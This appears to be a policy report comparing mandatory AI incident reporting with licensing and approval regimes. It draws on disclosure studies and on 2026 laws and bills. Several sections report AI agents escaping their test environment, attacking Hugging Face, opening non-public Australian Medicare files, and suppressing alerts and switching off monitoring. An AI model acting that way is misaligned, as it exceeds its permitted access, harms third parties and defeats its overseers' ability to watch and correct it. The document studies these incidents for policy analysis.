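Democrats will control the subpoenas when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested they will issue many. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of lawmakers' promises. Its entries for late November are mostly about Nvidia, with others about Google and the technology that immigration authorities use. Lau and colleagues add that Democrats and outside groups also want to examine how AI companies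 disclose safety incidents. Hawley will lose control of his subcommittee when the majority changes, so Democrats will have to decide whether to continue its investigation of OpenAI.

No federal law yet requires the companies to give these investigators regular reports, so the investigators will have to start with press stories, companies' own statements and whatever whistleblowers bring them. A committee could ask each large developer in January for copies of the internal-use summaries it already sends to California. The companies could refuse a request made by letter, but they would find it fairly hard to resist a subpoena for documents they have already written and filed.

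## Whether reporting duties change what companies do

Nobody has yet measured whether a reporting law makes AI safer. The first state law, California's SB 53, took effect only in January 2026. Economists have studied reporting duties in other industries for decades, and in several of those industries companies behaved better once they had to report, even though officials gained no new power to stop them. But almost all of the good evidence comes from reports that were public.

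### Mines that had to repeat a public record

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section required mine owners registered with the SEC to list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths at their mines in their financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the owner had to tell investors in a separate notice within four business days.

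All of these facts were already public. The federal agency that inspects mines had posted its findings online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. That let Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, measure what happens when a company has to repeat a known fact where more people will notice it. (A journal published the final version in 2017.)

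The study compared mines belonging to 151 SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners were not registered, before and after the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first to remove the effect of anything that affected all mines equally, such as a recession. Relative to the unaffected mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent and injuries fell by 13 percent. But coal mines also produced less for each hour worked, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue, or $900,000 a year for a mine with annual sales of $100 million.

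To test whether the disaster itself had frightened the big registered companies more than the small ones, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups had responded to that law alike. They also found no rise in the minor citations that companies didn't have to repeat in their financial reports, so inspectors probably weren't downgrading serious ones.

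The pressure seems to have come from investors. The owner's shares fell 0.41 percent on average after a notice of imminent danger, and mutual funds cut their holdings. Funds that advertise socially responsible investing cut theirs the most.

Who sees a fact can therefore matter a great deal, even after an agency has published it. This gives some support to sharing AI reports beyond the agency that receives them. But the mining reports repeated the findings of government inspectors, who visit underground mines at least four times a year and can fine or close them, whereas Northmere would report its own findings. Its investors would also never see a confidential report.

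### The plants that vanished from the data

The Toxics Release Inventory is probably the best-known American disclosure law. Congress created it in 1986, and it requires plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical to report how much they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1999. EPA (2024) reports that releases were 21 percent lower in 2022 than in 2013. Manufacturers' releases fell by 9 percent over that period, while the value they added to the economy rose by 14 percent, so a shrinking industry can't explain the decline.

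These figures have no comparison group, however. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and some of the plants would have cut their releases anyway.

The reporting threshold can also make a fall in releases look larger than it was. Suppose a plant has to report if it uses more than 10,000 pounds of a solvent a year. It uses 10,100 pounds and releases 4,000 of them. If it trims its use to 9,900 pounds, its releases fall by about 80 pounds, but it no longer has to report, so the database shows a fall of 4,000.

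Bennear's *What do we really know?* (2008) estimates, using Massachusetts data, that up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases may have come from plants that stopped reporting because of the thresholds. For example, if reported releases fell from 100 tons to 60, the true fall might have been only 24 tons. The thresholds also distort comparisons between plants. When Bennear sorted plants into quarters from cleanest to dirtiest, ignoring the thresholds put up to 45 percent of them in the wrong quarter, compared with 75 percent for random sorting.

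AI laws have the same weakness because most of them use a compute threshold. If a start-up shrank a training run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 0.95 × 10^26, the model would be about as dangerous as before, but the government might never hear of it. A legislator who saw fewer reports could easily conclude that the industry had become more cautious. The oversight body should therefore estimate how many runs fall just below the threshold, perhaps from chip sales and cloud records, and report that number too.

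### When only the regulator could see

*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar 2023) is the study that comes closest to testing confidential reports. Since 2010 the EPA has required more than 6,200 American facilities, which together produced roughly half of the country's emissions, to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions. The first reports were due on 30 September 2011, but the EPA did not publish them until 11 January 2012. The study used this delay to separate the effect of measuring and reporting from the effect of publication.

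Tomar found that US facilities' greenhouse gas emissions fell by 7.9 percent after their figures were made public, relative to similar facilities in Canada, which had disclosed theirs since 2004. He found no significant change while only the EPA could see the figures. In *Can a Greenhouse Gas Disclosure Rule Lead to Emissions Reductions?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), he writes that reporting only to the regulator "might not affect emissions."

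This is the most worrying result for anyone designing confidential AI reports, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main finding. Most facilities had no emissions records from before 2010, so Tomar had to estimate them statistically. The EPA also had the reports for only 103 days before they became public, so the result tells us little about a regime in which officials read confidential reports for years and ask awkward questions about them. However, the facilities knew the reports would be published, which gave them a reason to start cutting emissions early, and they apparently didn't.

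Tomar thinks the main cause of the reductions was benchmarking, in which managers compare their plant with its rivals. The spread of emissions within an industry narrowed by 20 to 31 percent after the data became public, and facilities with high emissions relative to their peers made larger cuts. The reductions were also larger in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, and among companies with ties to their representative in the House. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public.

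The political finding supports the case for reporting to legislators. Companies behaved as if they cared what lawmakers might do with the numbers, although the lawmakers had no power over any individual plant. Fines probably don't explain this, because the EPA could charge up to $37,500 a day for a missing or false report but had taken no enforcement action when Tomar wrote.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, by Yang, Muller and Liang, found that emission rates fell by 7 percent at power plants under the same programme. The two results aren't independent, since many of the same plants appear in both. But Tomar points out that the power plants' emissions were already public elsewhere, so the plants, like the mine owners, seem to have responded to wider attention.

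### Disclosure that fails

These successes are not typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reviewed a large body of research on mortgage forms, medical consent, police warnings to suspects and many other disclosures. They concluded that mandated disclosure usually fails to inform people or improve their decisions.

Their explanation is that a disclosure law requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them clearly, and readers have to notice, understand and act on them. Each new form also competes for attention with the forms people already ignore. Lawmakers keep adding forms anyway, because a disclosure rule costs the government very little and offends few people.

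Legislators are much better placed to use disclosures than a borrower reading mortgage papers, because they can hire specialists and question the company. But the point about lawmakers' motives applies fully to them, since a legislature can pass a reporting law to appear active and then leave the reports unread.

Later research can overturn even well-known evidence that disclosure works. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a letter grade for hygiene. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent, a result many advocates of disclosure have cited. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined it in 2019 with better data. A huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. It fell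 by as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

Other disclosures change behaviour for the worse. New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgery patients in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding very sick patients, who ended up worse off. An AI company can similarly choose easier safety tests, or keep its most dangerous experiments in a category that the report doesn't cover.

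Confidential feedback has also had disappointing results. The American College of Surgeons runs a programme that measures hospitals' complication rates and sends them the results privately. Many hospitals improved after joining, but two studies published in the medical journal JAMA in 2015 found that hospitals outside the programme had improved just as much. The comparison with AI reporting is loose because no regulator reviewed the hospitals' results, but the studies show why an improvement that follows a reporting law may not be due to the law.

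### From tons of carbon to the risks of AI

Emissions reports can be compared because a ton of carbon dioxide from one cement plant is the same as a ton from another. The EPA also tells facilities how to measure their emissions, and its software flags figures that look wrong. AI developers have no common unit for measuring danger. If Northmere's model completes 14 of 40 simulated break-ins and a rival's completes 20 of 50 different ones, those results don't show which model is more dangerous. A legislature that wants benchmarking to work would have to require every company to run some of the same tests.

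Benchmarking might also make companies less careful about safety. A cement maker that copies a rival's lower fuel use per ton saves money and cuts carbon. An AI developer could also save money by copying a rival that spends half as long on safety tests, so the gap between companies might narrow because the more careful one tests less. Reports that include results, such as how often safeguards failed, are less likely to have this effect than reports that only list effort.

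Confidentiality weakens nearly every source of pressure in these studies. If only a committee reads Northmere's report, investors, rivals and customers can't respond to what it says. The remaining pressure is the fear of a new law or an embarrassing hearing. Tomar's political results suggest that this fear can be real, but voters could also see the figures he studied. Confidential reporting would probably change conduct more if legislators published a short annual comparison of the companies with the secrets removed.

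It will be hard to learn whether reporting duties change what AI developers do. Christensen and colleagues could compare registered mines with unregistered ones, and Tomar could compare thousands of American facilities with Canadian ones. But the few leading AI developers all do business in California, so there is no obvious comparison group. The number of reported incidents is also a poor measure, since it might rise at first only because companies had started reporting them.

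### What companies disclose by choice

A reporting law has to improve on what companies already tell the public voluntarily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and several other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

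Part of the fall in scores came from harder questions and a different set of companies, so it doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. But the earlier rise clearly wasn't the start of steady progress. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The index measures openness, so a company could score well by fully describing a reckless practice.

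The 2025 scores came out a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline. If later scores rise only on the subjects the law covers, that would be some evidence that the law worked.

### SB 53's first year

Outsiders still can't tell how many incident reports California has received, because the first anonymous summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. They have more to examine in the companies' safety frameworks, which the law requires companies to publish and follow. According to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis, the law sets no particular standards for what a framework must contain, so a company can write one that is easy to follow.

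The first test of California's new AI safety law came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI rated the coding model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards against misbehaviour by models with that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

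OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had explained its reading in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little.

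It is hard to say who was right without knowing how OpenAI ran its tests. But the dispute is evidence that SB 53 changed something, because a year earlier the same complaint would have been about a broken promise rather than a possible violation with a fine of up to $1 million. The complaint relied entirely on published documents. No outsider could have made a similar one about the summaries of internal use, which are confidential.

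Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53 (McGuireWoods, 2025). His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine under the law is publicly known.

The state has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of missing signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped their test environment.

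The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, and a lawsuit under it can be based on a breach of another statute. The penalty for each violation is small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. Courts sometimes count a violation for every customer a company misled, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants a court order and any profits from the alleged violations.

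OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, at most about a third. Many of the others may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company can check, because the state says OpenAI refused to give details of them all. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also reports the state's claim that OpenAI left detailed questions unanswered.

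OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published about the attack. He also said the company had notified the organisations affected, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

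California got the figure of 80 from an investigation, although its reporting law, SB 53, had been in force for most of a year. OpenAI could perhaps have lost control of its agents 80 times without owing the state any incident reports. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, though a model's deception can sometimes count without death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A quarterly form with a box for "losses of control, including those that hurt nobody" would have given the state the number without a subpoena.

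### Two incidents and three clocks

Developers' deadline for reporting is 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, seven days in Representative Moran's bill and 15 days in SB 53. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how much the length of the deadline matters.

The first is the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not trace to its own agents until the 20th. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

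The second incident drew less attention in the United States. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a web portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. On 6 October, 110 days after the agent opened the files, the company faced questions at a parliamentary hearing.

For comparison, the table treats each American deadline as if it had applied to both incidents. The Medicare row gives ranges because OpenAI could have made its discovery on any day from 1 to 31 August.

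| Incident | Discovery | Due under 72 hours | Due under 7 days | Due under 15 days | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 23 July | 27 July | 4 August | Announced it publicly on 21 July |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | August | 4 August to 3 September | 8 August to 7 September | 16 August to 15 September | Told the government on 10 September |

Even the strictest reporting deadline would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI made its announcement the day after it traced the attack. The agents had stopped a week before the announcement.

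For the Medicare incident, a deadline would have helped a little. OpenAI discovered the incident in August and told the government between 10 and 40 days later, so it would have missed both the 72-hour and seven-day deadlines. It would have met the 15-day deadline only if it made the discovery on 26 August or later. No deadline that starts at discovery would have required OpenAI to tell the government before August, and by then at least 44 days had passed.

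The time from an incident to a report is the time the company takes to discover it plus the time the law allows:

total delay = discovery delay + reporting deadline.

Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three always saves 12 days. For Hugging Face, that would halve the time from the start of the attack to the report, from 24 days to 12. For the Medicare files, it would cut a total of between 59 and 89 days by a fifth at most. Legislators have argued mostly about the deadline, although in the Medicare case the time before the deadline started running was much longer.

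SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, as Goodwin (2025) explains, but the California Assembly analysis described it as running from the incident itself. A legislator who relied on the analysis would have expected a report on the Medicare files by 3 July. The deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice, which vary with the severity of the incident, also run from when the company becomes aware of it.

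A fairer rule would start the reporting period when a reasonably careful company would have noticed a problem, rather than when the incident occurred. If California can prove that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks, the period under such a rule would have started before the attack on Hugging Face began. The FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" test is close to this, but it depends only on facts the company already has, so the period might never start for a company that never checks its logs.

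Victims can sometimes report an incident before the developer does. Goodwin notes that members of the public can also send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI understood its own part in it, so it could have filed first, even without knowing whose agents were responsible. Public reporting wouldn't have helped with the Medicare files if, as it appears, the Australian government first heard of the intrusion from OpenAI.

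The surest way to shorten the discovery delay is to require companies to look for incidents. Suppose a law required developers to check, within a week of each test, whether their agents had connected to any outside system. If the check had worked, OpenAI would have found the Medicare intrusion by 25 June. SB 53's 15-day deadline would then have required a report by 10 July, 22 days after the test and two months before OpenAI told the Australian government. Without the check, a report would have taken at least 47 days, even under a 72-hour deadline.

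Such a rule goes beyond reporting because it tells companies how to monitor their models. It would also fail if the agents could tamper with the logs. According to the Associated Press, the complaint says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The logs would have to be kept on a system the agents can't reach, and an outside auditor should test whether they can reach it.

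## Reporting compared with licensing and approval

Under mandatory reporting, even a company that finds every incident and reports it the same day decides for itself whether to carry on, whereas officials make that decision under licensing or approval. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two systems is about whose judgment should prevail when the evidence is unclear.

### Who has to prove what

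Northmere reported that its model completed 14 of 40 simulated break-ins and that the true figure could be as high as 20. Nobody can say for certain whether such a model is too dangerous to sell. Under approval, Northmere would have to persuade an official that the model is safe enough, whereas under a reporting duty the doubt favours the company, because it can sell the model unless someone else has both the evidence and the power to stop it. Safety tests are still so crude that they usually leave this kind of doubt, so the side with the burden of proof will often lose.

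The burden of proof also determines what happens when officials do nothing, perhaps because they are short of staff or undecided. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the safety evidence and kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. If Kelsey had let the 60 days run out, the drug would have gone on sale in the United States by default. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies needed the FDA's express approval.

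### The case for reporting alone

The Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aeroplane because engineers broadly know how wings and engines fail. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, says that even the audits in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law rely on methods that don't yet exist. An official who has to approve models without a good test can only reject every model or rely on instinct.

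Dean Ball, who argued in 2024 that transparency should come first, thinks the standards will come mainly from experience. His Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*, written when he was about to join OpenAI, argues that companies learn which safeguards work by releasing models and watching how people use them. If he is right, a strict regulator could prevent companies from gaining the experience that the regulator needs to write its standards.

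Approval may also protect the leading companies. If an application costs $30 million in tests, lawyers and staff time, a developer with revenue of $30 billion would spend 0.1% of that revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $60 million would spend half. Ball points out that a frontier model earns back much of its cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Waiting for approval hurts a start-up more, because an established company can sell its previous model in the meantime, while a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

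Some conservatives are suspicious when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for regulation. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), the Patriot Post asks who would benefit most from his rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his latest proposals were received coolly outside his company.

Amodei used to argue that information had to come before rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but didn't know what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, hoping the evidence they produced would let legislators write precise rules later.

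Supporters of approval can reply that weak tests are a reason for caution, and that a regulator doesn't need a perfect test to refuse a model whose developer ran no biological tests. They can also point out that a threshold of 10^26 operations exempts nearly every start-up for now, although more start-ups will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of collecting reports first, has changed his mind about the need for more information. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and his main example is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. That evidence came from his own company, not from a reporting law. California's legislature had not yet received its first summary of incidents when he changed his position.

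### The case for approval

A power to refuse permission is most valuable before a step that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. Suppose Northmere publishes an honest report in September stating that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and releases the model the same day. Under a pure reporting duty, readers of the report would know about the danger but could not stop the release. Congress could respond with a new law, but even the TikTok law, which passed quickly, took fifty days. A law passed that late could still end access to a model that ran only on Northmere's servers, but if Northmere had published the weights, thousands of people would already have copies.

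Approval can also get more information out of a company than reporting does. A developer that skipped an awkward test may have nothing to report under a reporting duty, but its application for approval would be incomplete until it ran the test. However, a bad result under approval can prevent the company from releasing the product at all, which gives it a stronger reason to choose an easy test. If the company does its own testing, officials might learn less under approval than under a reporting duty that protects honest reporters. Approval therefore needs independent testers more than reporting does.

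Even the FAA, which Amodei takes as his model, has made serious mistakes. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft only after many other countries had. AI regulators would be just as tempted to delegate, since the companies employ most of the experts.

A rule that applies at release also misses what happens earlier. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests, which a requirement for approval before release would not have covered. Drug regulation had the same gap. While Kelsey was holding up approval of thalidomide, the American company supplied the drug for trials to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to nearly 20,000 patients.

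Some critics consider approval too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban is in effect an approval system that rejects every application. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate. If so, a regulator that used the leading companies' practices as its standard would approve dangerous models.

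### What a month's delay is worth

Approval delays every model, including the safe ones, in order to stop a few dangerous ones. It is worth the delay when

chance of hazard × harm × extra chance of stopping it > cost of delay.

Nobody has reliable figures for these, but invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose 1 percent of frontier models have a hazard that would do $100 billion of harm. Under reporting alone, the developer's own caution or public pressure stops 20 percent of the dangerous models in time. Approval stops 60 percent, so the extra chance is 0.4. The benefit of approval is

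0.01 × $100 billion × 0.4 = $400 million per model.

To estimate the cost of approval, suppose Northmere has revenue of $5 billion a year and loses only half of it while it waits, because it can still sell its old model. A 30-day review would cost about $205 million. If officials also wrongly hold back 5 percent of models for another six months, that adds an average of about $62 million per model. The total is $267 million, so approval is worth it. If the review takes 60 days, the total rises to $473 million, and approval is no longer worth it.

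Lost revenue is only a rough measure of how much a delay harms society. Customers lose the use of a better model, but rivals pick up some of the lost sales. The review might also cause little delay. Northmere finishes its training run at the end of May and doesn't plan to sell the model until September, so officials could review it in June without postponing the release. However, they would have to test a model whose safeguards weren't finished.

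The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Benefit at a low value | Benefit at a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hazard | 1% | $40 million (at 0.1%) | $4 billion (at 10%) |
| Harm | $100 billion | $4 million (at $1 billion) | $40 billion (at $10 trillion) |
| Extra chance of stopping it | 0.4 | $100 million (at 0.1) | $800 million (at 0.8) |

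With a cost of $267 million, the answer reverses in every row. But varying the extra chance of stopping a hazard changes the benefit only eightfold, while varying the chance of a hazard changes it a hundredfold and varying the harm changes it ten-thousandfold. The last two inputs usually decide the result, and nobody knows either of them even roughly. If the harm is $100 billion, approval is worth its cost when more than about one model in 150 has the hazard. Two people who agree completely on how a regulator would work can still disagree about approval because one thinks one model in 50 has the hazard and the other thinks one in 5,000 does.

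The formula is much less useful for the worst outcomes. If someone believes that a model could end civilisation, almost any delay will seem justified, even if the chance is tiny and little more than a guess. The extra chance of stopping a hazard could also be negative, because a company that feared refusal might keep its best models in-house, where a rule about release wouldn't apply to them.

### How a voluntary scheme became a veto

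As written, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is milder than any reporting duty. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers in the White House's voluntary scheme give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order also states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

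Ten days later the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had requested the limit. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it.

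Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House, came to the same conclusion as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He complained that nobody, including the officials who gave permission, knew what a company had to do to get it. He expected officials to refuse until someone wrote a standard. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the pro-regulation advocacy group ARI, likewise describes an administration that regularly holds back models on unspecified criteria.

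Ball doubted that the government had the staff to write a good standard. He wrote that officials had fired a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, within days of hiring him, and that the rest of its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Reports need expert readers too, and without them the government misses warnings. A licensing office that lacks experts may instead delay a safe model for months or let a dangerous one go on sale with an official endorsement.

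A power to approve is also easier to abuse than a right to receive reports. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one party early access to the best models before an election, or that approves a company the president's family has invested in and refuses its competitor. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the company was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department. The Center concedes that the restriction may have been legitimate, but outsiders can't easily tell, because the administration published no rules to judge it by.

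These events support the critics of approval, but they also weaken the case for reporting alone. The administration used export controls because Congress had passed no law giving it power to approve AI models. A future administration that is frightened enough will probably do the same. If an AI statute gives officials no power to stop a model, they may still stop one, without published standards, deadlines or a clear route to court.

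### What the current proposals would do

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint stays closest to reporting. Once CAISI had enough staff, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not approve or block anything. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The government would in effect write part of the report, which should make the report more believable, and publication would add pressure that confidential filings don't create.

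The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require much fuller disclosure. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), developers would have to give the Department of Energy information about a model's data, weights and architecture before deployment, but the model wouldn't have to meet a minimum standard. MIRI, a research institute that worries about human extinction, supports the bill but regrets that it wouldn't require disclosure before training or internal use. The bill would also require that Congress receive a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the plan could recommend licensing.

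Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that comes closer to requiring approval. Their American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk. The developer could generally deploy the model only if it implemented the NSA's recommendations. But it could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, as drug companies could before 1962. That rule protects companies from a slow or understaffed agency, but an overloaded reviewer would let models through unchecked. The NSA knows a lot about hacking, but it would need help with the parts of the review that cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

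Nine days later, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It combines safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and a targeted power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would let states pass stronger rules, and its sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

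Anthropic has asked for stronger government powers than OpenAI has, although its proposals have varied. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted Trump's order to go further and require testing. Under Anthropic's June framework, outside testers would check models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

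The draft bill that the company showed lawmakers in October was narrower, and closer to an emergency power than to an approval requirement. It would let the government block a release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed stricter rules than he had in June. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, and officials could block training and internal use as well as release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and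 officials could extend the wait.

Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day version of this wait. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that reasoning, a company that was the only one to wait 90 days could lose most of its lead, which is a good argument for a law that makes everyone wait.

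The table lists these proposals roughly in order of how much power they give officials. It includes the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency power works much like the one in the SAFE AI outline.

| Proposal | Can officials stop a model? | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, as written | No | The developer releases the model |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No | The developer can release the model after the deadline |
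| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as MIRI describes it | Only if the developer hasn't disclosed it | The developer can release the model after disclosure |
| SAFE AI Act outline and FRONTIER Act | Only in an emergency | The developer releases the model |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | Yes, through NSA recommendations | The developer can release the model after the deadline |
| Executive Order 14409, in practice | Yes | The model stays restricted |
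| Amodei's November proposal | Yes, including training and internal use | The wait before AI research ends after 60 to 90 days |

The order appears twice because the administration's conduct differed greatly from the order's text. The administration's practice in the summer was stricter than any of the three bills or the SAFE AI outline.

### Routine reports with an emergency power

The FRONTIER Act combines routine reports with a power to intervene. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. The company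 could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Congress would receive every order, along with a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power. For ordinary incidents, it would receive only an annual report with anonymous totals, starting by January 2028, according to the bill's text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

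An emergency order would also give Congress time to decide whether to change the law. Suppose Northmere discovers a grave danger on 10 July 2027 and reports it within 72 hours, and the Secretary issues a provisional order on 16 July. That order would expire on 30 August, and a final order issued that day would last until 28 November. Together, the two orders would restrict the model for 135 days, nearly three times as long as Congress took to act on TikTok.

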